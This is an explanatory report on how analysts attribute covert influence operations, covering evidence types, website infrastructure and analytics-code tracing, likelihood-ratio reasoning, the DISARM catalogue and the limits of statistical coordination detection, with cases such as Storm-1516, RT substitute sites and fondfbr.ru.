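# Attributing influence operations and establishing whether AI was used

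## What attributing an influence operation means

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape opinion or politics while hiding the identity or aims of the people behind it. It usually uses fake social media accounts, websites that imitate news outlets, and paid go-betweens who pass a story along. Attribution is a reasoned claim about who carried out an operation or who is responsible for it. Governments use such claims to justify sanctions and expulsions, and platforms often publish them when they take down networks of accounts.

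Published definitions of influence operations vary, mostly in how much weight they give to deception. Facebook's *Threat Report* (2021) defined them as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal" and counted governments, companies, politicians and fringe groups among those who run them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines them as attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is responsible or what those people want. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga and a Ukrainian partner centre, requires only coordinated activities that influence an audience to the influencer's benefit. Taken literally, that covers an ordinary advertising campaign. Deception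 creates the need for attribution, because an openly issued message, such as a press release, already identifies its source.

Open propaganda differs from a covert influence operation because its source is disclosed, as when RT or Sputnik, both Russian state media, publishes a slanted story under its own name. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, call attribution relatively straightforward in such cases, provided the analyst can rule out a forgery.

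Spam is harder to separate from influence operations, because spammers also run fake accounts in bulk and post about politics when it draws clicks. The difference is the motive. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, Facebook left schemes that use political topics to pull readers onto ad-filled websites outside its main category for influence operations, "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy limits that category to networks in which false identities are central and whose operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. The same accounts can be used for both spam and influence operations. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found at least seven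 accounts from a commercial marketing network among those spreading false stories about Armenia. Researchers at Clemson University had earlier watched that network switch from promotional posts to political ones, probably for pay.

Sincere political speech is the hardest case for attribution, because a covert network may post exactly what honest citizens think. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, likely Chinese, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for rising household electricity prices. Many people sincerely hold that view, and OpenAI called the debate legitimate even though it has a stake in it. The accounts were deceptive about who was posting. Pamment and Smith describe an older case, in which Facebook removed a group in 2018 that an adversary had set up to inspire a demonstration. Hundreds of real people had already signed up to attend. An attribution applies to whoever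 ran the group, not to the people who planned to march.

Much of the published evidence concerns a few long-running campaigns. Spamouflage is a China-linked network of fake accounts that spreads praise of the Chinese government and attacks on its critics across many platforms. Doppelganger, known for fake copies of Western news sites, is the work of a Russian contractor called the Social Design Agency, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026). Storm-1516 is a Russian operation active since at least August 2023. It plants invented stories, often in staged or deepfake videos, and spreads them through paid influencers, foreign media and CopyCop, a network of fake news websites. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, runs CopyCop.

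These names are labels for patterns of behaviour, and analysts don't always draw the lines in the same place. In a 2025 report from its parent body, the SGDSN, the French agency VIGINUM, which tracks foreign digital interference, treats CopyCop as separate from Storm-1516, a network of more than 290 sites that several Russian actors use. By that definition, an article on a CopyCop site isn't automatically a Storm-1516 article. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* uses the name "CopyCop (Storm-1516)", as if the two were one. EU DisinfoLab and its partners use the term "information manipulation set" for a cluster of behaviours, tools and tactics that probably belong to one actor, which they place midway between a single incident and a full attribution.

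### Five separate claims

A headline such as "Russia used AI to swing the vote" contains five claims: that the accounts were coordinated, that particular people operated them, that a state sponsored the work, that the operators used AI, and that the campaign had an effect. The operators do the work, and the sponsor orders, pays for or directs it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can easily be true while another is false.

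Suppose a coastal town is debating a new naval base, and forty accounts posing as residents post near-identical complaints within ten minutes of each other, on instructions from a single office. The accounts are coordinated, but an investigator wrongly traces them to a marketing agency that once used the same server, when another customer of that server ran them. Now suppose the agency did run them. The neighbouring state that fears the base might look like the sponsor when the client was a hotel owner who wanted the land. If the neighbouring state did pay, the oddly fluent posts that made everyone think of a chatbot might have come from two hired translators. If the agency did use a chatbot, the council might still have rejected the base over its cost before any member saw a post.

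In one investigation, DFRLab concluded that eighteen Armenian-language websites had a common origin, but said that the technical analysis did not by itself tie them to Storm-1516 or to a named operator. It ran the same tests on a group of established Turkish outlets, where more than half of the stories in the investigation had first appeared. It found no meaningful sign of coordination among those outlets, which suggests that carrying the same story is weak evidence of working together.

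Investigators also don't have to establish the claims in order. OpenAI's 2026 case began with AI use, which it could see in its own accounts. Operators very likely based in Russia had used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI could also see that its models had not written the articles on the institute's website; of 36 that it sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. It could not determine how the operators, the institute and a handful of real people in Israel were related, and it named no sponsor. The operation appeared to have little effect. Typical posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

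Official labels can blur the claims too. Meta's current definition of "foreign interference" requires only that the operators be in a different country from their audience, so a network with that label could belong to a private company with no state client, even though the term sounds like an accusation against a state. In Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), the corresponding category covered both foreign actors and anyone working on behalf of a government. Meta later split the two, and the current text has no separate category for government interference.

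### Four grades of precision

Even a sound attribution may name very little. Smith and colleagues distinguish four grades, from the coarsest to the finest:

1. Actors based in a country. The investigator knows the territory from which the operation ran, and no more.
2. Individuals associated with an organisation. The trail leads to a foreign military, for example, but doesn't settle whether these people were carrying out government policy.
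3. An organisation associated with a state or acting on its behalf. Something ties the organisation to the government, such as a procurement contract.
4. Identified individuals working for an organisation on behalf of a state. The investigator knows who did the work and under which authority.

OpenAI's finding about the Burke Institute accounts identifies only the country. EU DisinfoLab's account of Doppelganger identifies a contractor. Ukrainian intelligence makes a more specific claim, which appears in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026): that Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for Storm-1516's servers and AI tools, and that a GRU officer named Yury Khoroshenky coordinates the group.

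A more precise claim has more parts that can be wrong, and its precision doesn't make it better supported. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has its own reasons to publish such names. VIGINUM found further information on Khoroshenky but called him only a "potential" officer of the unit, and DFRLab notes that the agency couldn't confirm his direct involvement. Analysts therefore state their confidence separately from the claim itself, usually as low, moderate or high.

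Loose wording hides which grade a claim has reached. Pamment and Smith single out "Kremlin-backed", which might mean a payment, an order or mere sympathy. They also discuss the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm that became notorious after the 2016 American election. It probably acted on the Russian government's behalf or under its instructions, but the government didn't own it, which let President Putin distance himself from it. In similar cases, platforms often use phrases like "individuals associated with", and readers can't always tell whether the evidence is thin or the platform is being diplomatic.

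### The evidence matrix

The most widely used scheme for sorting the evidence comes from the same 2022 report, which Pamment and Smith wrote for the Riga centre and its sister institution, the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats. The scheme classifies evidence by three types and three data sources, and adds a legal and ethical assessment. Technical evidence consists of digital and financial traces. Behavioural evidence is how accounts and sites act, and contextual evidence covers the content's message, timing and audience, and who benefits from it.

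| Source of data | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual | Legal and ethical assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (anyone can find it) | Domain ownership, IP addresses, economic ties | Posting, cross-posting, sharing and following | Content, narratives, language, political context, who benefits | Lawsuits, research ethics, danger to the investigator |
| Proprietary (a company holds it) | Data from the platform's own systems | The same, with fuller platform data | The same, plus earlier takedowns with suspected links | Political and commercial interests, data protection |
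| Classified (a government holds it) | Intercepted signals, company data obtained by warrant | The same, plus intercepts and human informants | The same, plus secret geopolitical assessments | Strategy towards the actor, political interests, data protection |

One of the report's model cases illustrates the matrix. A researcher joins a closed social media group that mixes false claims about vaccines with sound health advice. She records what the accounts post and whom they follow (behavioural), studies the messages for their apparent purpose (contextual), and follows links from several accounts to a web domain that belongs to a public relations firm (technical). The firm's website mentions a relevant contract. She now has a plausible operator and a lead on a sponsor, although she has nothing to enter in the classified row and cannot see most of the platform's data. Joining under a false name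 may also have broken the platform's rules, an issue that belongs in the last column.

Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations and found that 95 percent analysed either the political context or the narratives, while 15 percent looked into who owned a website. Public attributions thus rely on the kind of evidence that Pamment and Smith consider the most subjective. Asking who benefits is useful for forming a suspicion, but several countries may want the same outcome, and an operator can frame a rival. In March 2024, for example, Storm-1516 spread a story that the US State Department was secretly running Doppelganger with help from exiled Russian dissidents.

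Legal and ethical considerations can prevent a well-founded attribution from being published. A government may keep quiet to protect an informant, so silence from an official body is poor evidence that it knows nothing. An analyst may decline to name a European citizen who repeats pro-Kremlin messages, because free expression protects that person, but may name them after finding a direct link to a Russian company.

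Other organisations soon took up the scheme. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) kept the three kinds of evidence and left out classified sources. Palmertz (2025) said in *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, a talk on a revised version, that the scheme had also informed Recorded Future's methods and a tool of the EU's diplomatic service.

### Why cyberattacks are easier to attribute

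The practice of attributing influence operations comes from cybersecurity, where investigators have had more evidence. Forensic evidence can usually show whether somebody broke into a network, and intruders tend to reuse recognisable tools. Microsoft considers the two tasks different in kind because attributing a cyberattack depends on technical signatures, while an influence operation may leave few of them, so analysts must also use behaviour and context. Those clues are often generic, since thousands of unconnected people can repost the same video or repeat the same slogan in the same week.

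Influence operations also lack clear boundaries. An operator may seed material on obscure sites long before a campaign begins, or join an existing argument. Once real people take up the story, it is hard to distinguish the person who started it from those who passed it on, some of whom don't know where it came from. Unlike an intrusion, which has a victim and breaks the law, posting a misleading opinion is usually legal, so police and intelligence agencies often have no grounds to step in, and the investigator works without their powers. Smith and colleagues add that platforms' restrictions on data access in 2024 and 2025 have made open-source work even harder.

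With so little evidence, analysts make two opposite mistakes. Palmertz describes over-attribution, or drawing a firm conclusion from weak signals, and "linkage blindness", the failure to connect incidents that belong together. Over-attribution is more likely when analysts expect a particular culprit, and election seasons lead people to expect one.

Attributing an influence operation is more like attributing a cyberattack when the operation builds its own websites. Somebody has to register the domains, rent the servers and install the page templates, and people who do this dozens of times take shortcuts that leave traces.

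## Infrastructure and money trails

To find the rest of a network, an analyst starts with one suspicious website, collects its technical traits and searches public databases for other sites that share them. Each match is a new candidate, and the analyst repeats the search with its traits. This is open technical evidence in the evidence matrix. It can show that several sites have a common operator, but it rarely reveals who the operator is, and it reveals even less about a sponsor.

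### Registration, hosting and certificates

WHOIS, a public lookup service, shows when a domain name was registered, through which registrar, and sometimes the owner's name and email address. Careless operators occasionally give their real details. *Network analysis and attribution*, a chapter of a handbook for journalists, reproduces the record of a self-described "Youth Analysis Group", whose listed owner was the finance department of Russia's Far Eastern Military District. But registrars don't check names against identity papers, so the details can also be false. Indicator, a publication for online investigators, describes a fake copy of the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, probably the work of Doppelganger. Its registration record gave the name of Leonid Nevzlin, a shareholder in the real paper, so an investigator who looked it up might have taken the site for genuine.

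Careful operators pay a privacy service to list its details instead of theirs in a domain's registration record. The registration date is still visible, but thousands of unrelated domains share it. Dates become useful when a batch of suspect sites were registered within a few days of each other.

Name servers translate a domain name into an IP address, the numerical address of the computer that holds the site. A large hosting company gives the same name servers to many customers, so a match between two sites usually identifies only the hosting company. A match is a much better clue to who runs them when an organisation runs the name server for itself.

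A shared IP address normally means a shared server, and sharing is common. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that a fifth of domains shared an address with more than 1,000 others, and that a single address served 382,000. Disreputable hosts also put many sites on one server. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) examined a "bulletproof" host, one that tolerates customers other companies would reject, and counted 1,159 domains there, 372 of them at one address. Two sites that share an address at such a host used the same hosting company, but different people may have run them.

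Certificates let a site encrypt its connection with visitors, and issuers enter them in public logs. An analyst can use the logs to see roughly how long somebody has maintained a site and which domain names share a certificate. Two names on the same certificate usually had the same manager. The main exceptions are sites that use Cloudflare or similar services, which sit between a site and its visitors to absorb attacks. The Information Laundromat, a free comparison tool from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and the University of Amsterdam, comes with a warning that these services put unrelated customers on shared addresses and certificates.

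### Analytics and advertising codes

Most site owners want to count their visitors, and some want to sell advertising space. Google and its competitors give each customer an account code for these purposes. The customer pastes it into the page's source code, where anyone can read it. An owner with twenty sites will often use one account for all of them, because that puts the figures on a single dashboard. The shared code can link the sites even when they have unrelated names, separate servers and hidden registrations. In *Betrayed by Your Dashboard*, Starov, Zhou and colleagues (2018) started with codes on known malicious pages and found about 11,000 further domains that used the same accounts.

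A shared code suggests a common owner because unrelated sites rarely have the same one. For *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (2022), Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues crawled nearly a million popular sites and found that about 88 percent of Google's advertising codes appeared on only one site. When sites shared a code, the researchers could often confirm a common owner from the copyright and privacy notices. One cluster consisted of 45 national sites of the electronics company Philips, and another had more than 140 sites of singers and bands whose record labels all belonged to Warner Music.

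A single code can appear on a very large number of sites with different owners. Some companies manage advertising for other people's sites and require their clients to use the company's code. The code of Blogger, a blogging service, was on more than 364,000 sites. Starov and colleagues found a similar problem with hosting companies, which replace a suspended site with an error page that has its own analytics code. Without a filter, every suspended site would have looked like part of one criminal network, so they ignored any code that appeared on more than 500 domains.

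Copying also produces false matches. People who build phishing pages, which imitate a bank or employer to steal passwords, often copy the real site's source code and forget to remove its analytics code, according to Help Net Security's *Detecting and tracking phishing campaigns through web analytics identifiers*. An influence operation that clones a newspaper's site could make the same mistake, and a naive search would then link the fake site to the newspaper.

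The absence of a shared analytics code is weak evidence that two sites have different operators. Akamai's *Phishing Detection via Analytic Networks* reports analytics codes on only 874 of 28,906 phishing domains. Google has also changed how it handles these codes, which makes the usual search harder, according to Indicator.

### Tracing the substitutes for RT

The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik took effect on 2 March 2022, and copies of RT's sites soon appeared at new addresses. Balint, Wildon and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of the sanctions on Russian state-affiliated media in the European Union*, a study for ISD, set out to find them. They began with the known domains of RT and of Rossiya Segodnya, the state media group that operates Sputnik, and looked for four kinds of connection:

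- an official RT social media account had shared the new address;
- the new domain had the same name server details as a known one;
- the two domains led to the same IP address;
- the two sites had the same Google Analytics code.

The researchers counted a domain as affiliated only if they could confirm at least two of the four criteria. They also checked registration dates for signs that somebody had bought domains in batches.

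The search found 19 substitute RT sites that were identical to the originals in look and content and that readers in the EU could open. Twelve of them dated from after the ban. In June 2022, an average of 86 percent of their audience was in the EU.

The two-indicator rule stops a single coincidence from putting a site in the network, but it gives weak and strong indicators the same weight. RT more or less acknowledged actualidad-rt.com on 24 March, when it told followers of its Spanish Twitter account to try that site if the usual page failed. The name server ns1.rttv.ru is similarly specific to RT. But the domains from after the ban mostly used name servers of Megafon, a Russian telecommunications company, and a match on those is much weaker evidence. A name server and an IP address can also come from the same hosting contract, in which case a site would pass the test on effectively one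 piece of evidence.

In a second search, Balint and colleagues looked for websites that carried RT's articles about Ukrainian refugees, and attributed sites to RT only when they could link them to its infrastructure. They found 14 domains and subdomains with such links. Seven German-language ones dated from 6 April and three Spanish ones from 8 April. Two of the registration records named TV-Novosti, RT's parent company. Another five sites were exact copies of RT, but the researchers couldn't tie their servers to RT and left them unattributed. A further 112 sites reprinted whole RT articles. Thirty-two of those used GoDaddy, a big American hosting company, which the researchers did not treat as a sign that GoDaddy was complicit. Seven had the same registrant, so the researchers inferred that they formed a network, but not one that belonged to RT.

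Only three of the 14 RT-linked domains had a Google Analytics code. An analyst who relied on the best single indicator would have missed most of them.

The distinction between copying RT and belonging to it also explains why later domain counts differ so much. Before Germany's 2025 election, ISD's *The Achilles heel of EU’s media sanctions* tied 20 domains and 11 subdomains to RT through registration records, the websites themselves and server addresses. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *New Information Laundromat tool used to analyze how RT.com skirts sanctions* counts roughly 400 domains, but that figure covers sites that carried RT's content, including aggregators and fake local news outlets.

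Smith and colleagues present the 2022 study as a case about RT and Sputnik, but Balint and colleagues found no substitute domains for Sputnik. A successor doesn't have to reuse anything from its predecessor. DFRLab's *How Sputnik Czechia’s successor adapted to circumvent sanctions* (2026) describes a rebranded Czech operation that has a website and a Telegram channel under new names and runs on anonymised infrastructure outside Czechia.

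### How much a match is worth

The value of a match depends on how often unrelated sites would match. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match if two sites have the same operator divided by its probability if they don't. Bayes' rule then uses this ratio to update the odds that the sites share an operator.

Odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

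Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an analyst has 100 candidate sites and good reason to think that one of them belongs to a known network. Each candidate has odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1 percent. One candidate shares an IP address with a known member of the network. If 10 percent of sites with the same operator share an address with that member, and 5 percent of unrelated sites do too, the likelihood ratio is 2. The candidate's odds rise to 2 to 99, which is still only a probability of about 2 percent.

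Suppose the candidate site shares an analytics code instead. If half of the sites with a common operator have the code, compared with one in a thousand unrelated sites, the likelihood ratio is 500. The odds become 500 to 99, a probability of about 83 percent.

That still leaves a one-in-six chance of error, and the result depends heavily on how many unrelated sites are assumed to have the code. If cloning is common enough that one unrelated site in a hundred has it, the ratio drops to 50 and the probability to 34 percent. The size of the search matters just as much. In a pool of 100,000 candidates with one genuine member, a ratio of 500 gives a probability of only about half a percent, because around a hundred unrelated sites would also have the code. Analysts who search the whole web for a code therefore need to check what else the matching sites have in common.

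Ratios can be multiplied only if each match adds information beyond the others. Suppose two sites have the same IP address, mail server and name server, all of which came with one hosting package. Given the matching address, the other two would match whether or not the sites have the same operator, so their ratios are close to 1 and the probability stays near 2 percent. An analyst who collected ten traits of that package, gave each a ratio of 2 and multiplied them would get 1,024, and would wrongly put the probability at 91 percent.

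A shared address and a shared analytics code usually come from separate decisions. Multiplying those two ratios gives 1,000, which also works out at 91 percent, but this time the figure rests on two separate decisions. Indicator recommends grouping traces by the decision that created them and counting each decision once. It also suggests checking whether the traces could have diverged if the hypothesis were wrong.

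### The case of fondfbr.ru

Smith and colleagues apply the same techniques to a single domain, fondfbr.ru, which investigators had identified as the origin of a fabricated story that Ukrainian authorities forcibly deported children to Spain. The site belongs to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded the Internet Research Agency.

The lookup showed a domain registered through REG.RU, a major Russian registrar, with "Private Person" listed as the owner. The IP address also served about 1,700 other sites. A new certificate appeared about every 90 days from Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for free and doesn't verify its customers' identities. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a pattern of cheap, anonymous, scalable infrastructure, though they accept that each trait also occurs in harmless setups.

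None of these traits is much evidence of an influence operation. One would expect a Russian organisation to buy a Russian domain from a major Russian registrar. An IP address with 1,700 sites is ordinary for shared hosting, and treating it as a sign of an influence operation would implicate every site on it. Let's Encrypt certificates normally last 90 days, so the regular renewals reflect the issuer's rules more than anyone's operational security. The "Private Person" entry is a little odd, since charities usually register under their own names, but it hid very little because the foundation uses its own name on the site and the Russian press had reported who founded it.

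The traits aren't independent either, since a customer looking for a cheap website could easily get a shared server and a free certificate in one purchase. The RT study compared domains with one another, but these findings describe only one domain. None of them matches it to a second site that investigators had already tied to an operation.

Without the public link to Prigozhin, the technical evidence shows only an inexpensive Russian website, and the suspicion comes from the false story on it. The link makes the case fairly strong even before anyone looks up the server. As an illustration, if the link made the odds 4 to 1 that the site was part of a Russian influence network, and all the hosting traits together had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the probability would rise from 80 to 83 percent. Smith and colleagues do say that the traits matter most in combination with the known association,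 but their summary lists six technical items, which makes the technical evidence look stronger than it is.

Linking the site's founding to Prigozhin doesn't establish who has run it since he died in August 2023, or on whose instructions.

### Proxies, resellers and planted traces

Operators who expect an investigation can make all of this harder. A site behind Cloudflare shows Cloudflare's address instead of its own. Databases of old name server records sometimes preserve the site's earlier address, but not if the site was behind a proxy from the start. Virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxy servers can also hide the operator from the hosting company, so the company's login records lead only to another rented machine. Some operators abandon their domains and servers after a short time and buy new ones.

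Resold hosting hides who is behind a site, even when no one intends it to. A wholesaler rents servers to a reseller, which rents space to a marketing firm that builds sites for its clients. Public records may name only the wholesaler, which may not know the site exists.

Planted traces are worse because they point to a particular innocent party. Analytics codes are public, so anyone can copy a rival's code into a page. They can also add someone else's cryptocurrency address, byline or social media link. Even an IP address can mislead, since a domain's owner can point it at someone else's server. Whoever controls a page controls everything on it, so five planted links are no stronger evidence than one.

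Some traces are harder to forge than others. A stranger can paste RT's analytics code into a fake site but can't make RT's official account promote the site. A frame-up is also unlikely if archived copies show that two sites had the same code for years before either attracted attention.

### Following the money

Domains, servers and advertisements cost money, and Smith and colleagues consider financial evidence among the strongest kinds because funding is harder to disguise than content or behaviour. Unlike a shared code, a payment record can supply a name. If the money came from a ministry or a state contractor, the record is evidence about the sponsor as well as the operator.

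Outsiders see only a small part of the money trail, and the nearest thing they have to an open financial record is the advertising code in a page's source. According to Papadogiannakis and colleagues, an account with AdSense, Google's advertising service for website owners, has one holder, who can't transfer it. Two sites with the same AdSense code are therefore earning money through the same account, which may belong to the owner, a business partner or an intermediary. Google knows which of these it is, but the source code doesn't show it.

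Many blockchains are public ledgers, so analysts can follow cryptocurrency transfers and group together wallets that seem to have one owner. To connect a wallet with a person, they usually need something from outside the ledger, such as an exchange's customer records. Card payments and bank transfers to a hosting company are visible to the companies involved, and to police or courts with the legal power to demand the records. Pamment and Smith say that open sources rarely contain the technical evidence a strong attribution needs. Without the payment records, for example, a reader can't check the Ukrainian claim that a GRU unit paid for Storm-1516's servers.

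Payments can mislead too. The name on an invoice may belong to a front company or a reseller, or the operator may have used a stolen card. A genuine payment from a government to a public relations firm proves that the two did business, but the contract might have been for tourism advertising. To tie the money to an operation, an investigator has to match it to particular domains, servers or advertisements and check that the dates fit.

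Many influence operations never set up infrastructure of their own. One that works only through social media accounts may have no domain, server or advertising account, so outside investigators have to work from what the accounts do and how they write.

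## Behaviour patterns and language clues

When people run dozens of accounts from one office, the accounts post within minutes of each other, repeat the same text and go quiet at the same hour, and their creation dates fall in the same week. Analysts call these patterns behavioural signatures. A good signature is evidence that the accounts don't act independently, but it rarely identifies the people behind them. Language clues have a similar limit, because they are evidence about who wrote the text, not who paid for it.

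### Signatures of shared control

In a Telegram campaign about Ukrainian corruption, Smith and colleagues found channels reposting the same content one to three minutes apart. Many of the posts came from a single channel, and channels posing as local Ukrainian media passed them on. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments under the posts of Ukrainian news outlets. The wording matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia. The matching text is better evidence than the timing, because strangers don't independently write the same paragraph. Any follower with notifications switched on can repost within three minutes. Even so, the matching text doesn't prove that anyone told the commenters to post, because a volunteer who reads the channel can copy its templates too.

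The order of publication can also reveal an operation. At least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets carried an invented story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other. The state news agency RIA Novosti credited the story to the Telegram channel of a propagandist, Andrey Marochko. But TASS, another state agency, had published it before he did, so his post can't have been the origin. Smith and colleagues also noticed that three outlets ran the same text and picture at the same moment, and inferred that the outlets used central publishing software. That inference is weaker, because ordinary newspapers also print agency copy unchanged.

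Batches of new accounts are another common sign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Trolling Stone", an operation that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The operation's Facebook pages posed as Argentine news outlets and were all created on 14 or 15 October 2025. Operators can avoid this pattern by buying older accounts. A page called "Kenya Watchtower", part of a separate operation that OpenAI named "No Bell", was originally called "Farmtown5".

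Account names can also share a pattern. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) examined 68 accounts, 21 of which had names made of the word "user" and a string of 12 to 14 digits. TikTok assigns such names to people who don't choose one, so a single example is very weak evidence of coordination. These accounts also posted identical content in sync and used synthetic voices, which makes an innocent explanation much less plausible.

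Working hours are weaker evidence of an operator's location than they seem. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts used to draft emails for "Nimbus Hub Consulting", supposedly a Hong Kong firm, inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. This looked more like an attempt to recruit sources than an influence operation, but the same clues apply. The users were mostly active during mainland Chinese business hours. Hong Kong, Singapore, Manila and Perth share Beijing's time zone, so the hours were equally consistent with the cover story.

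### The DISARM catalogue

To compare operations, analysts need common names for what operators do. DISARM is an open catalogue of these names, with about 391 entries by Smith and colleagues' count. In *Foreign information manipulation and interference defence standards*, Newman (2022) presents it as a shared language that lets different organisations record incidents in the same form. DISARM follows a similar catalogue for cyberattacks and sorts behaviour by level of detail. A tactic is a broad aim, such as spreading false reports about a battle. A technique is a way of pursuing that aim, such as passing off video game footage as real. A procedure is the exact method, including the graphics settings and capture software.

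Smith and colleagues suggest that these codes let analysts "fingerprint" an actor, recognising it by its repeated methods. They coded a campaign claiming that Poland planned to annex western Ukraine, using tags that included deceptively edited images, the impersonation of a news outlet and content adapted to several languages. Those tags describe the campaign accurately, but they would also fit a great many campaigns by other actors.

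*Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) groups DISARM techniques into seven strategies and looks for them in 80 incidents from 2014 to 2024. Operators put out a new narrative in 97.5 percent of the incidents, distorted an existing one in 66 percent and flooded the discussion in 64 percent. If a suspect always puts out new narratives, and 97.5 percent of all operations do, the likelihood ratio for that trait is 1.03, which is practically no evidence. Combinations of strategies are more distinctive, but only about 30 different ones turned up across the incidents, so many operations had the same combination as another.

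Describing operations by 391 behaviours gives far more detail than describing them by seven strategies, and more detail would separate actors better. A fair test would be to remove the names from operations whose authors are known from other evidence and see whether analysts could sort them by actor using only their DISARM codes. Neither group of researchers ran such a test.

Procedures are the most promising level, because there are many ways to do the same thing and people settle into habits. But a distinctive procedure may identify only a contractor who works for several clients. Newcomers can also imitate successful methods, because published investigations describe them in detail. Investigators can disagree about the culprit even when the methods are well recorded. Newman used DISARM to catalogue Ghostwriter, a campaign that criticised NATO to audiences in Poland, Lithuania and Latvia,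 and notes that investigators have attributed it to more than one country.

### Measuring coordination

Researchers have tried to replace analysts' judgment with statistics. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A program lists what each account did, such as the links it shared or the hashtags it used, and connects any two accounts that did the same thing. It then gives each connection a weight, removes the weak ones and looks for tight clusters among the rest.

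The weights matter because some shared actions are much rarer than others. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues adapted a formula from research on scientific co-authorship:

Weight of a connection = sum, over all shared items, of 1 ÷ (number of accounts that used the item − 1)

If only two accounts share a link, that adds 1 to the pair's weight. If 1,001 accounts share a link, that adds 0.001 to the weight of each pair. The full model also discounts actions far apart in time.

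In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), Vargas, Emami and Traynor ran an early test of whether they could use such networks to distinguish covert campaigns from legitimate groups. They trained a classifier on ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states, and compared them with members of the US Congress, British MPs, academics and random users. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the method finds) and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.98 on new activity from campaigns it had already seen, but 0.71 on unfamiliar campaigns, mainly because it flagged more legitimate activity. The lower score is the relevant one for investigators, who usually need help with unfamiliar campaigns.

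Picking out the individual accounts is harder still. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tried to recover the members of 26 known operations from a mixture of their accounts and ordinary ones. Their best result was a median F1 of 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same posts, compared with 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods. For this result, they gave the program the number of accounts to look for, which an investigator wouldn't know. When they pooled all seven kinds of action, median precision was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on how they modelled chance. At those rates, 78 to 96 of every 100 flagged accounts would be ordinary users.

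How much coordination a method finds depends heavily on how much coincidence it expects. Two people may post at the same time because they live in the same city or because a famous account has just said something outrageous. Iannucci and colleagues compared four models of such coincidences across nearly 200 pairings of an operation with a type of action. They classed 84 percent of the pairings as easy to detect under the model that allowed for the fewest coincidences, but only 36 percent under a model that treated a rush to a popular item as normal.

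Small groups are especially hard to find. The researchers scored each pair of accounts on how closely their timing matched, scaling the scores so that unrelated pairs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. By their formulas, fast methods can detect a group of 200 among 10,000 accounts if its pairs average about 0.36, but the pairs in a group of 20 have to average about 5.3. A small operation can therefore go undetected in a large conversation without taking special precautions.

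A program may report a cluster even when it can't find the operation. Theory predicted that detection was impossible in six of the combinations under the most permissive model. The program still found a significantly dense group in all six, but none of them contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection might have. A published diagram of a tight cluster is therefore poor evidence of an influence operation unless the researchers also show the same method's results for ordinary users.

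*Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) compared states' covert operations with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time, and found no statistically significant evidence of cooperation between any pair of countries tested. An earlier study without this comparison had reported strategic cooperation among the operations of thirteen states. Accounts from the Egyptian and Emirati operation had seemed to retweet those from Qatar's unusually often, but the comparison gave a p-value of 0.49, so the pattern was well within what ordinary users produced. The researchers had comparison data for only some known operations, so states may still cooperate in the others.

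All these error rates depend on lists of accounts that Twitter removed, and relying on those lists can make a method look worse or better than it is. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) points out that a method gets a worse score for finding a real operation that Twitter missed. Iannucci and colleagues warn that Twitter may have caught mostly the operations with obvious timing, in which case the methods would do worse against careful operators than the published scores suggest.

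### Activists who look coordinated

Even a perfect coordination detector would flag people who coordinate openly. For example, it is normal for a charity to write a message and ask its supporters to post it. Other people come to act alike without any organiser, which *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls organic synchronisation.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied established methods to 4.5 million tweets from late 2023. It kept only the most similar 0.001 percent of account pairs and found 541 accounts in 11 coordinated groups. Widely shared misleading claims appeared in only three groups, while the others focused mostly on advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. The count of misleading posts may be too low, because a language model screened 191 posts and a researcher checked only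 the 12 it flagged.

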